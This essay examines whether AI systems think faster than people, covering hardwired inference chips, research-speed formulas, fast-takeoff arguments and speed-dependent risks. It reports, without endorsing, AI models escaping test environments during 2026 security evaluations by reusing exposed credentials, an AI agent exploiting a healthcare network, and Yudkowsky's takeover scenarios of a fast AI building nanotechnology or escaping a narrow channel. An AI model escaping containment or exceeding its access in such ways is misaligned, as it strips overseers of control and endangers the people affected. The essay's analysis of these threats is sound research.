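Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has long studied brains and AI hardware, argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require. Cannell estimates that it performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. With a millionth of that energy, each operation would have roughly one electronvolt, about what a chip would need to process a single bit reliably, and Cannell thinks that is too little for everything a synapse does. Reversible computers might be able to do it with that little energy, but he expects them to be much larger, more sensitive to errors or worse in some other way.

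If Cannell is right, Yudkowsky's older claim that a brain could run a million times faster without getting hotter is wrong for ordinary computers. A faster brain is still possible, but it needs more power. At the brain's efficiency, running 10,000 times faster would take 100 kilowatts, about as much as 140 H100s. If chips are a hundred times less efficient than brains, it would take 10 megawatts. At 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs $950 an hour, or about ten cents for each of the 10,000 subjective hours. Critics of the efficiency argument made the same point more generally, saying that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so developers can buy more of it.

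A commenter on Erdil's post estimated that a working processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.01 for a brain. He took this 100,000-fold gap as a sign that silicon could run the brain's computations far faster. But chips reach that density only in thin sheets surrounded by cooling equipment, and a solid block of them the size of a brain would give off a megawatt.

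Memory is a more serious problem for existing chips, as it was for the imagined brain copy running on 2010 GPUs. Cannell estimates that a brain stores about 10 terabytes. A hundred recent high-end GPUs could hold a network that size, but would run it at only about human speed.

Cannell and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether intelligence needs so much parallel computation. Yudkowsky argued that a designer who can run a billion operations in sequence each second, instead of 100, should need fewer operations in total. Cannell answered that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it carries out one instruction at a time. Yudkowsky could still be right that a serial program could achieve general intelligence with little computation, but nobody has found one, and the systems that work best rely on very large parallel layers.

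### A language model cast in silicon

In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas introduced HC1, a chip with a model's weights built into its circuits. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, reported that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, Cerebras runs the same model at about 2,000 tokens a second and Groq at about 600.

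HC1 avoids the memory floor because it never has to fetch the weights. An ordinary chip that read eight billion 4-bit weights for every token would need 68 terabytes a second of bandwidth to match HC1's speed, more than eight times what a B200 has. HC1 has around 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. That is fewer than seven per weight, so it can't have a full multiplier for every weight, and it takes 59 microseconds per token, much longer than the serial steps alone would require.

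HC1 writes 17,000 tokens a second, about 2,000 times Steinhardt's estimate of the speed of human thought. In this narrow sense, a machine thousands of times faster than a person already exists. But the model it runs dates from July 2024 and is far weaker than current ones. The blogger and programmer Willison (2026) took the model's age as a sign that new models take a long time to get into silicon. Taalas also compressed the weights to three or six bits each, which Bajic acknowledged made the answers somewhat worse. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

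A finished chip cannot run a different model, although Taalas left room for small sets of adjustable weights that fine-tune the built-in one. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months, but SiliconANGLE describes that as the time to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory. If so, manufacturing would add to the wait.

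Model size is the bigger obstacle. Taalas's second chip, HC2, is meant for models with about 20 billion weights. Bajic planned to use it for a frontier model by winter, but a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 such chips, and the delays between them would slow the model down.

### Hard-wiring a larger model

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes how to hardwire GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, into chips. Chipmakers print circuits with photomasks, a kind of stencil, and a set for one advanced chip costs about $30 million. The obvious design would need more than 200 different sets, costing over $6 billion.

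Their solution works because a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. One unit in this model receives 2,880 inputs and would normally need 2,880 multiplications. Liu and colleagues instead run wires from all the inputs with the same weight to the same place, add them up there and multiply the total once, since *ax* + *ay* = *a*(*x* + *y*). This leaves only 16 multiplications. The pattern of the wires stores the weights, and the wires sit in the upper layers of the chip, so all the chips can share 60 of their 70 photomasks.

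With this method, the model fits on 16 chips. Liu and colleagues estimate the one-time cost of designing and producing them for several models:

| Model | Weights | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| GPT-oss | 120 billion | $184 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The estimate for the smallest model looks reasonable, since Taalas spent about $30 million on its first product. New weights for the same GPT-oss design would cost another $44 million. Nobody has built the larger machines, and the GPT-oss results come from detailed chip layouts and simulations.

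The paper reports a total throughput of almost 250,000 tokens a second, but the machine works on up to 216 texts at once, so each user gets about 1,160. Liu and colleagues list Cerebras's existing service at 2,940 tokens a second on the same model, apparently for one user. The paper's design would make tokens far cheaper in bulk, but it would not produce a single chain of reasoning faster than existing systems do.

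### Who would pay for it?

The engineer who proposed a circuit for every weight didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. That is true of GPUs, which leave most of their multipliers idle when they serve one user quickly. It is less of a problem for hard-wired chips, because while one user's token passes through layer 20, the other layers can work on other users' tokens. A provider can therefore serve many people without slowing anyone down.

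However, a provider would have to commit to one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and a better version in November, and the gap between them was about as long as Taalas needs to prepare a chip. The largest AI companies can afford half a billion dollars, but much of it would be wasted if customers switched to a better model before the chips had paid for themselves.

Chipmakers see a market for speed. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. AMD also developed a system with Cerebras for customers who need very fast responses. NVIDIA designed its Groq 3 LPX racks for a market where speeds approach 1,000 tokens a second per user, which is 20 times the usual speed but not thousands of times.

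Many customers would gain little from even faster models. On the GDPval office tasks, running code and opening files took about 12% of the original time. If nothing else changed, going from 750 to 17,000 tokens a second would finish those tasks only about 1.5 times as fast. Long chains of reasoning that rarely use tools would benefit much more. A 13-million-token chain takes three days at 50 tokens a second, but would take 13 minutes at HC1's 17,000. A mathematician might pay a lot for that speed if someone hard-wired a model good enough to find a proof.

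## Does the record weaken the case for a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for institutions to respond. Minds that think 10,000 times faster than people would make this easy to imagine, since they could do a thousand subjective years of research in about five weeks. The strongest current models do office work perhaps 10 to 70 times as fast as a professional, and HC1 generates text faster only by running a much weaker model. Some arguments for a fast takeoff require much more speed than that, but others hardly depend on speed.

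### Arguments with and without fast minds

The speed explosion, in which ever faster researchers design ever faster computers, works only if thinking speed rises with each generation of chips. For language models at standard speed, it hasn't. The strongest ones wrote about 50 tokens a second in early 2024 and still do, largely because developers have used better chips to run more capable models and serve more users. If the researchers don't get faster, each doubling of computer speed takes two years, and the total time grows without limit instead of adding up to four years, as it did in the 1996 calculation.

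I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that are better at designing machines, whatever their speed. A third argument relies on the number of AI workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

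Once AI systems did as much research as people, total research effort would start growing at close to the rate of AI research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten years. It predicts that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. This acceleration would not require any single AI to think faster than a person.

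### Is a crowd as good as a fast thinker?

A commenter on Erdil's 2024 post doubted that greater numbers could substitute for greater speed, writing that serial speed accelerates history but throughput doesn't straightforwardly do so. At 10 to 100 times human speed, decades of thought pass in a year. As Yudkowsky argued in 2013, new ideas build on old ones, so a thousand people who start today can't use a discovery that one of them will make next year.

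People who share this view add that countries with ten times the population don't obviously produce ten times the discoveries. This is weak evidence, because countries also differ in wealth, schooling and much else. The usual reply is that AI companies can run millions of copies of a model, which try many approaches at once and share results almost immediately. Much research also consists of separate tasks that can run in parallel, such as testing a hundred variations of a training method.

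A simple formula can express both positions:

research labour = s × N^p

Here *s* is the speed of each researcher, *N* is the number working in parallel, and *p*, which is between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort. If *p* is 1, doubling the team helps as much as doubling its speed, and if *p* is 0, extra workers add nothing. Speed has no exponent because a team that thinks twice as fast also argues, coordinates and reads reports twice as fast.

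Matching a tenfold gain in speed takes 10^(1/p) times as many workers. That is about 22 times as many if *p* is 0.75, 100 times if it is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times if it is 0.3. If *p* is 0.5, a million copies running at human speed do as much research as one copy running a thousand times faster.

The formula can overstate the benefit of adding people because it sets no upper limit on how much they speed up the work. A problem that needs ten years of thought in strict order takes ten years however many people work on it. The formula therefore suits a large research programme with many projects better than a single hard problem.

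Nobody seems to have measured *p* for AI researchers. Economists have used the same exponent in growth models since the 1990s, when Charles Jones introduced it to describe researchers "stepping on toes" by duplicating each other's work. They usually assume a value, often between a half and one, because historical data can't isolate it. When the number of researchers in a field doubles and discoveries don't, the researchers may be duplicating work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find.

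The value for AI could be higher or lower than for people. Copies can share files and working notes in full, which should reduce duplication. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so voting among many answers often helps little.

### When is it worth paying for speed?

The formula can show whether a company with a fixed budget should buy fast copies or many slow ones. Suppose a fast mode multiplies speed by *a* and multiplies the hourly cost of running a copy by *k*. The company can then afford only *N*/*k* copies, so its research labour changes by a factor of *a*/*k*^*p*. Paying for speed is worthwhile if

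p < ln a / ln k

Anthropic's first fast mode was 2.5 times faster and cost six times as much per token. Providers charge by the token, and a copy that writes 2.5 times faster uses 2.5 times as many tokens per hour. The mode therefore cost 15 times as much per hour, which put the threshold at 0.34. If it had cost six times as much per hour, the threshold would have been about 0.51.

| Fast service | Speed | Price per token | Cost per copy per hour | Worth buying if p is below |
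|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | 8× | 3× | 24× | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast from March 2027 | 8× | 6× | 48× | 0.54 |

The table uses the providers' top speeds and assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same eightfold gain that NVIDIA announced for GPT-6 Astra. Early in 2026, paying for extra speed in research made sense only if copies heavily duplicated each other's work, but by November it made sense at values of *p* that economists consider ordinary.

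A company that owns its chips pays the cost of running them, not the list price. On the B200s that SemiAnalysis tested, each token cost about seven times as much at 2.5 times the speed, which puts the threshold for *p* at about 0.32. An AI developer with *p* at 0.5 would do better to run more copies on that hardware and would have little reason to push serial speed to its limit.

### How AI 2027 combines copies and speed

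*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, combines many AI copies with faster work. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in March 2027. Together they match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithms improve only four times faster than normal because coding is just one part of research.

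By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times faster, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. Algorithms improve at about 50 times the normal pace, which is again slower than the labour alone would suggest, because the company doesn't have enough computing power for experiments.

*AI 2027* assumes speeds of 30 and 50 times human speed, which are close to what exists. Current systems do office work at 10 to 70 times human speed on standard service, and Ultrafast service probably exceeds 50. Chips haven't delivered thousandfold thinking speeds, but that doesn't count against the scenario because it doesn't assume them. Its more demanding assumptions are that the AIs will be good enough to replace researchers and that there will be 300,000 of them.

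It is possible to estimate how much the missing speed would have mattered. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software depends on both labour and computing power for research:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

(The 0.55 is not an estimate of *p*. It describes how far labour can make up for a lack of computing power, while *p* describes how far numbers can make up for a lack of speed.) Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with 300,000 AI copies of equal skill and keeps the same computing power for experiments. Putting the labour formula into Greenblatt's gives these rates of progress, compared with the human team:

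| Speed ratio of each copy | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6× | 4.8× | 10× |
| 10 | 9× | 17× | 37× |
| 50 | 22× | 41× | 90× |
| 10,000 | about 400× | about 760× | about 1,700× |

With *p* at 0.5 and a speed ratio of 50, progress is 41 times faster, close to the figure in *AI 2027*. Minds 10,000 times faster than people would have multiplied that by another 18. Even so, 41 years of progress in one year would be a fast takeoff by most standards. With no speed advantage, the same workforce would manage about five years of progress per year.

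The size of the human team is hypothetical, and nobody has tested Greenblatt's formula on anything like a 10,000-fold increase in labour. Under the formula, more thought can also compensate without limit for a fixed number of experiments, though at a declining rate. Critics find this assumption the hardest to accept.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Some researchers expect a takeoff without new hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms, and the better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which improve the algorithms further. Whether this speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

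Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate whether AI progress will explode. It uses a ratio, *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If research inputs grow 50% a year and efficiency grows 100%, *r* is 2. In the models Davidson discusses, progress explodes when *r* is above 1 and fizzles out when it is below 1.

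Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers, and that the total research needed to reach efficiency *A* grows as A^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in the speed explosion. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and growth gradually slows.

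Serial speed can affect the result of this argument, even though the argument leaves it out. Research inputs have grown largely through hiring, so an estimate of *r* based on the number of researchers already includes the losses from duplicated work. If better software made each AI think faster instead of adding copies, those losses would disappear and *r* would effectively become *r*/*p*. If *r* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.5, adding copies would lead to a fizzle, but speeding them up would raise the effective value of *r* to 1.4 and lead to an explosion.

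In practice, developers can turn only part of a gain in efficiency into speed. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a model a quarter of the size generates text twice as fast. The same chips can then run twice as many copies at twice the speed, producing four times as much text in total. This gives an effective *r* of about 1.05 in the same example, just above the threshold. The input values are only illustrative, but the result suggests that a modest amount of extra speed could matter when *r* is close to 1.

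Davidson considers the objection that *r* looks higher than it is. Many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Companies have been increasing the size of their training runs, which makes past discoveries look better every year. During a software explosion, computing power would stay almost fixed, so new discoveries wouldn't get this boost.

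Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year before. In another invented example, a company compares its new algorithms with last year's in a larger training run and measures a gain of about three times. At last year's scale, the gain would have been 2.5 times. His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies calculate these gains, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

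### When experiments take a fixed share of the time

Computing power limits AI research because most ideas have to be tested. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers with AI help can prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but still need cluster time, electricity and clean data to run them. Faster labour then mostly lengthens the queue for chips.

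Amdahl's law shows how strong this limit could be. If waiting for experiments takes a share *e* of a research project's time and everything else speeds up by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 50× faster | Thinking 10,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9× | 14.5× | 20× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.6× | 5.0× |
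| 50% | 1.8× | 1.96× | 2.0× |
| 80% | 1.22× | 1.24× | 1.25× |

If experiments take up half of a team's time, Amdahl's formula implies that thinking 10,000 times faster would make the team about twice as productive, only about 2% more than at 50 times faster. Under Greenblatt's formula, with computing power fixed, the team would be about 160 times as productive. The results differ because Amdahl's formula assumes that the team needs just as many experiments as before and that each takes just as long.

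Another commenter on Erdil's post gave the example of an AI that does ten years of engine design in a day and produces a thousand designs. A factory builds them all in parallel in a month and tests them for another month. If the AI needs ten rounds of this, the project takes about 20 months, while people would need a century for the design work alone. This is a 60-fold speedup, and making the AI think faster would hardly raise it.

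The commenter who had argued for serial speed replied that fast minds would instead avoid projects with slow steps, use a few carefully chosen experiments to build good simulators, and then do most of their testing in simulation. The first commenter doubted that simulators could be accurate enough for materials or medicine, where the published data are full of gaps and errors. Both commenters agreed that slow steps matter, but they disagreed about how many a very good thinker can avoid.

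AI research has an advantage over engine design because its experiments run on computers. A team can test ideas on small models, stop unpromising runs early, or run many tests at once if it has enough chips. Above all, it can choose its experiments better. If it needs only half as many experiments, the ceiling in the table doubles, and greater speed becomes more useful.

### How much faster AI research has become

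OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, presented this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured running time, not output. The figure works out at about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every person at work, far fewer than the hundreds of copies per person in *AI 2027*.

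The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. The company had more chips by then, so faster agents may not be the only reason. OpenAI listed computing power among the limits on progress and expected it to matter more as other limits shrink. In August, security rules reduced the computing power going to its most advanced models by 59% in a week, and researchers moved most of the freed power to experiments on other models. This suggests they had plenty of ideas they had lacked the chips to test.

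The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported in November that agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

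These numbers show that the agents became more skilled and that OpenAI ran more of them, but they don't show that any agent thought faster. The need for human help also limits how much speed can achieve. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent does a person's six hours of work in ten minutes but waits an hour for somebody to answer a question, its speed ratio falls from 36 to about 5.

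METR published a report in November on progress at Anthropic. According to O'Shei, METR found that the pace of overall progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported that AI tools made researchers twelve times as productive. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and had to omit most of its most informative evidence from the public version.

If these numbers are right, Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of the share of Anthropic's research that AI hasn't sped up. AI caused 80% of the doubling, so it would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. For a twelvefold gain in productivity to have so little effect, about 52% of the work must have stayed at its old speed. The true share could be smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's *Notes* include a more careful estimate by Thomas Kwa, who argued in July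 that an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied more than a twofold gain per researcher.

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more experiments, so a sensible company also buys more computing power for research. Once he includes this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. AI would then have contributed at most a 1.5-fold speedup, and in the same calculation at least 64% of the work would have stayed at its old pace.

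In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, he suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later. That would explain its speedup without AI systems doing the research.

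Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. If reasoning models caused the speedup, longer chains of serial thought sped up progress on tests by making each model more capable, not by letting it do research sooner.

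### Better predictions and a sudden change in trend

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results for 13 models, tested on code that the models had not seen in training. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws imply that the decline should have slowed.

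In perplexity, this is a change from about 2% a year to 14%. The result reflects better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. It isn't directly related to speed, because a model gets the same loss whether it takes a millisecond or an hour to make its predictions.

AI research agents could have caused the rapid improvement, but an ordinary explanation also fits. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in about March 2026, it gained the benefits of two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. If so, the rapid improvement should end when OpenAI has caught up.

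There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact, and notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, but points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved enormously through reasoning and other later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and also warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning.

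Two broader indices of capability show no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might then be much better at predicting text but gain less from writing out long chains of reasoning. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the drop in loss is weak evidence that AI research as a whole has become seven times faster.

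### Can models choose better experiments?

Experiments limit progress less if AI systems choose them well. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well they do so on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model uses the same agent, so none can score higher by programming better. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 or 120 hours of wall-clock time.

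Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 experts. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing, counted in sequence, gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt.

Skill that reduces the experimental time AI needs may matter more for takeoff than another tenfold increase in thinking speed. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI does everything else ten times faster, the project speeds up 1.8-fold. If AI also needs 2.3 times less experimental time, the project speeds up 3.7-fold, and the maximum speedup, however fast AI thinks, rises from 2-fold to 4.6-fold.

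The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores show no such acceleration. One possible reason is that scores level off late in an attempt, so an expert might need twice as much computing to gain the last few points. A slightly better score would then produce a much higher multiplier. With only eight problems, and as few as two experts on some, the estimated three-month doubling time could easily change.

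*TasteVal* also gives the model a problem to solve, while researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Agents in METR's RE-Bench tests lost their early lead over people because their later attempts were hardly better than their first. Extra speed does little for a model like that, but it would help much more if the model's ideas kept improving with more time. Once agents match people no matter how long both work, companies could automate most of the kind of AI research that RE-Bench covers.

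### How much slower a takeoff would be

The argument that the record weakens the case for a fast takeoff begins with how much time people would have to respond. If getting from human-level to far superhuman AI takes a small team 20 years of sequential thought, it would take less than 18 hours at 10,000 times human speed and almost five months at 50 times. Five months would give companies time to notice what is happening, governments time to discuss it and engineers time to shut a system down.

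Companies also have to run fewer copies of a model if they want each one to run faster, and copies duplicate each other's work. Experiments need chips, and new chips depend on factories that take years to build. At the companies that use AI most heavily, much of the research process still seems to run at its old pace, and models are still worse than people at judging research proposals. On this view, AI research will become a few times faster, and most of the advantage of faster thought will be lost to waiting for results.

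The opposing case is that a takeoff does not require thousandfold speeds. *AI 2027* assumed a speed ratio of 50, which services can already reach on some work. Forethought's argument requires only a growing number of copies, and it holds even if they duplicate much of each other's work. With *p* at 0.5, a workforce that grows 25-fold a year still increases its research output fivefold a year, compared with growth of a few per cent for people. A software explosion depends on *r*, which nobody outside the companies can estimate well. Models are also getting better at choosing experiments, which would ease the tightest limit.

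The second case is stronger for a takeoff that lasts months or years, and the first is stronger against one that lasts hours or days. If experiments limit progress, minds thousands of times faster than people would not have produced a sudden takeoff either, so the absence of such minds changes little. It matters most for research that needs almost no experiments, such as mathematics and the theory of algorithms. In those fields, a speed ratio of 10,000 would have compressed centuries of work into weeks, while a ratio of 50 compresses a career into a year.

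## Which dangers depend on machines acting faster than people can respond?

Speed makes a machine more dangerous when it can finish doing harm before anybody stops it. How much it can do in that time depends on how much faster than people it works and how long they take to respond. An engineer on call might answer an alarm in 15 minutes, while a company might need a day to gather the right people and decide what to do. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch software flaws that attackers already exploit.

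The table shows how much subjective time a machine would get during each of these delays:

| Human response | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 70 | Ratio of 400 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 17.5 hours | 100 hours | 28.5 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 10 weeks | 1.1 years | about 2,700 years |
| 87 days | 2.4 years | 17 years | 95 years | about 240,000 years |

Today's standard services do office work at about 10 to 70 times human speed, and the estimated range for the fastest services goes up to 400 times. Some arguments about AI risk hold only if the speed advantage is close to that in the last column. Others hold at a ratio of ten, or with no speed advantage, because they depend on how many machines act at once.

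### From proteins to nanotechnology in a week

The scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter depends on enormous speed. It starts with an AI that thinks a million times faster than people and has just learned to predict how proteins fold. The AI orders custom proteins from laboratories, gets somebody to mix them, and uses the result to build molecular machines, which then build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

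At that speed, a week is about 19,000 years of subjective time, and Yudkowsky thought the AI might use it to find a quicker route to what he called rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that can change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Once it had them, events would happen on the AI's timescale, and people would have lost before they finished thinking that they should do something.

At a speed ratio of 50, the same week gives an AI only about a year to think. If each round of proteins takes three days to arrive and the AI needs 20 rounds of trial and error, the project takes two months however fast the AI thinks. The one-week version therefore requires an AI that gets nearly everything right the first time, which depends more on the quality of its thinking than on its speed.

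Yudkowsky offered the scenario partly as a forecast. He also called absolute power a conservative assumption for engineers, because a design that would hurt people if the AI were all-powerful is a bad design even if the AI is less powerful. Evidence that machines think more slowly than the scenario assumes doesn't refute that argument.

The speed of AI development affects which safety strategies people can try. Yudkowsky wrote that if AI made no sudden jump in intelligence, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs safe instead of relying on the first one. Laws could help, for example by penalising researchers whose AIs cause damage. He thought this kind of strategy could take decades. Current speeds don't guarantee that much time, but they leave far more than a week.

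Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, puts the reader in the position of a confined AI. The stars begin to change brightness, one every second, and people realise that the changes form a binary message. Almost all of Earth's brainpower goes into decoding it. The people turn out to be living in a simulation whose creators think far more slowly than they do. The signal carries less than 11 kilobytes a day, but the people learn a great deal from it because they have so long to study it. The story suggests that restricting an AI to a narrow channel won't keep it harmless.

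This also depends on an extreme speed ratio. If one bit arrived every second, a mind a million times faster than ours would have eleven days to think about each bit, while a mind 50 times faster would have 50 seconds. In any case, developers haven't tried to limit the information AI receives. They train models on a large part of the internet and often give them access to it.

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, which didn't require brilliant deductions.

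### The flash crash

A machine doesn't need to think to act faster than people can respond. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules.

US regulators concluded that one large sale set off the May 6 flash crash. At 2:32 p.m. an investor started selling 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, at first bought the contracts, then started selling them and passed many back and forth among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold even faster.

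By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause interrupted the loop, though it was too short for people to confer. Regulators took months to work out what had happened.

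FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. The rules that followed, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes, combine several delays:

- From June 2010, a sharp move in a share's price within five minutes stopped trading in that share for five minutes.
- A system approved in 2012 instead blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.
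- A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

Whole-market halts already existed in 2010, but the lowest threshold for one was a 10% fall in the Dow, so the flash crash didn't trigger a halt. Encyclopedia.pub describes the newer rules as inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

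A crash can happen quickly without fast machines being the cause. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) studied sudden price changes that lasted only milliseconds. In at least 60% of them, a single order accounted for the largest part of the change, so feedback between trading programs was probably not the main cause.

### Acting before an organisation can meet

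An AI with a speed ratio of ten can do ten days' work in the day a company takes to arrange a meeting. It may therefore finish before the people at the meeting decide what to do, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

Cyberattacks are the closest real example. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with hardly any further instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. That is enough time for a security team with a good alarm to respond, but probably not for a committee.

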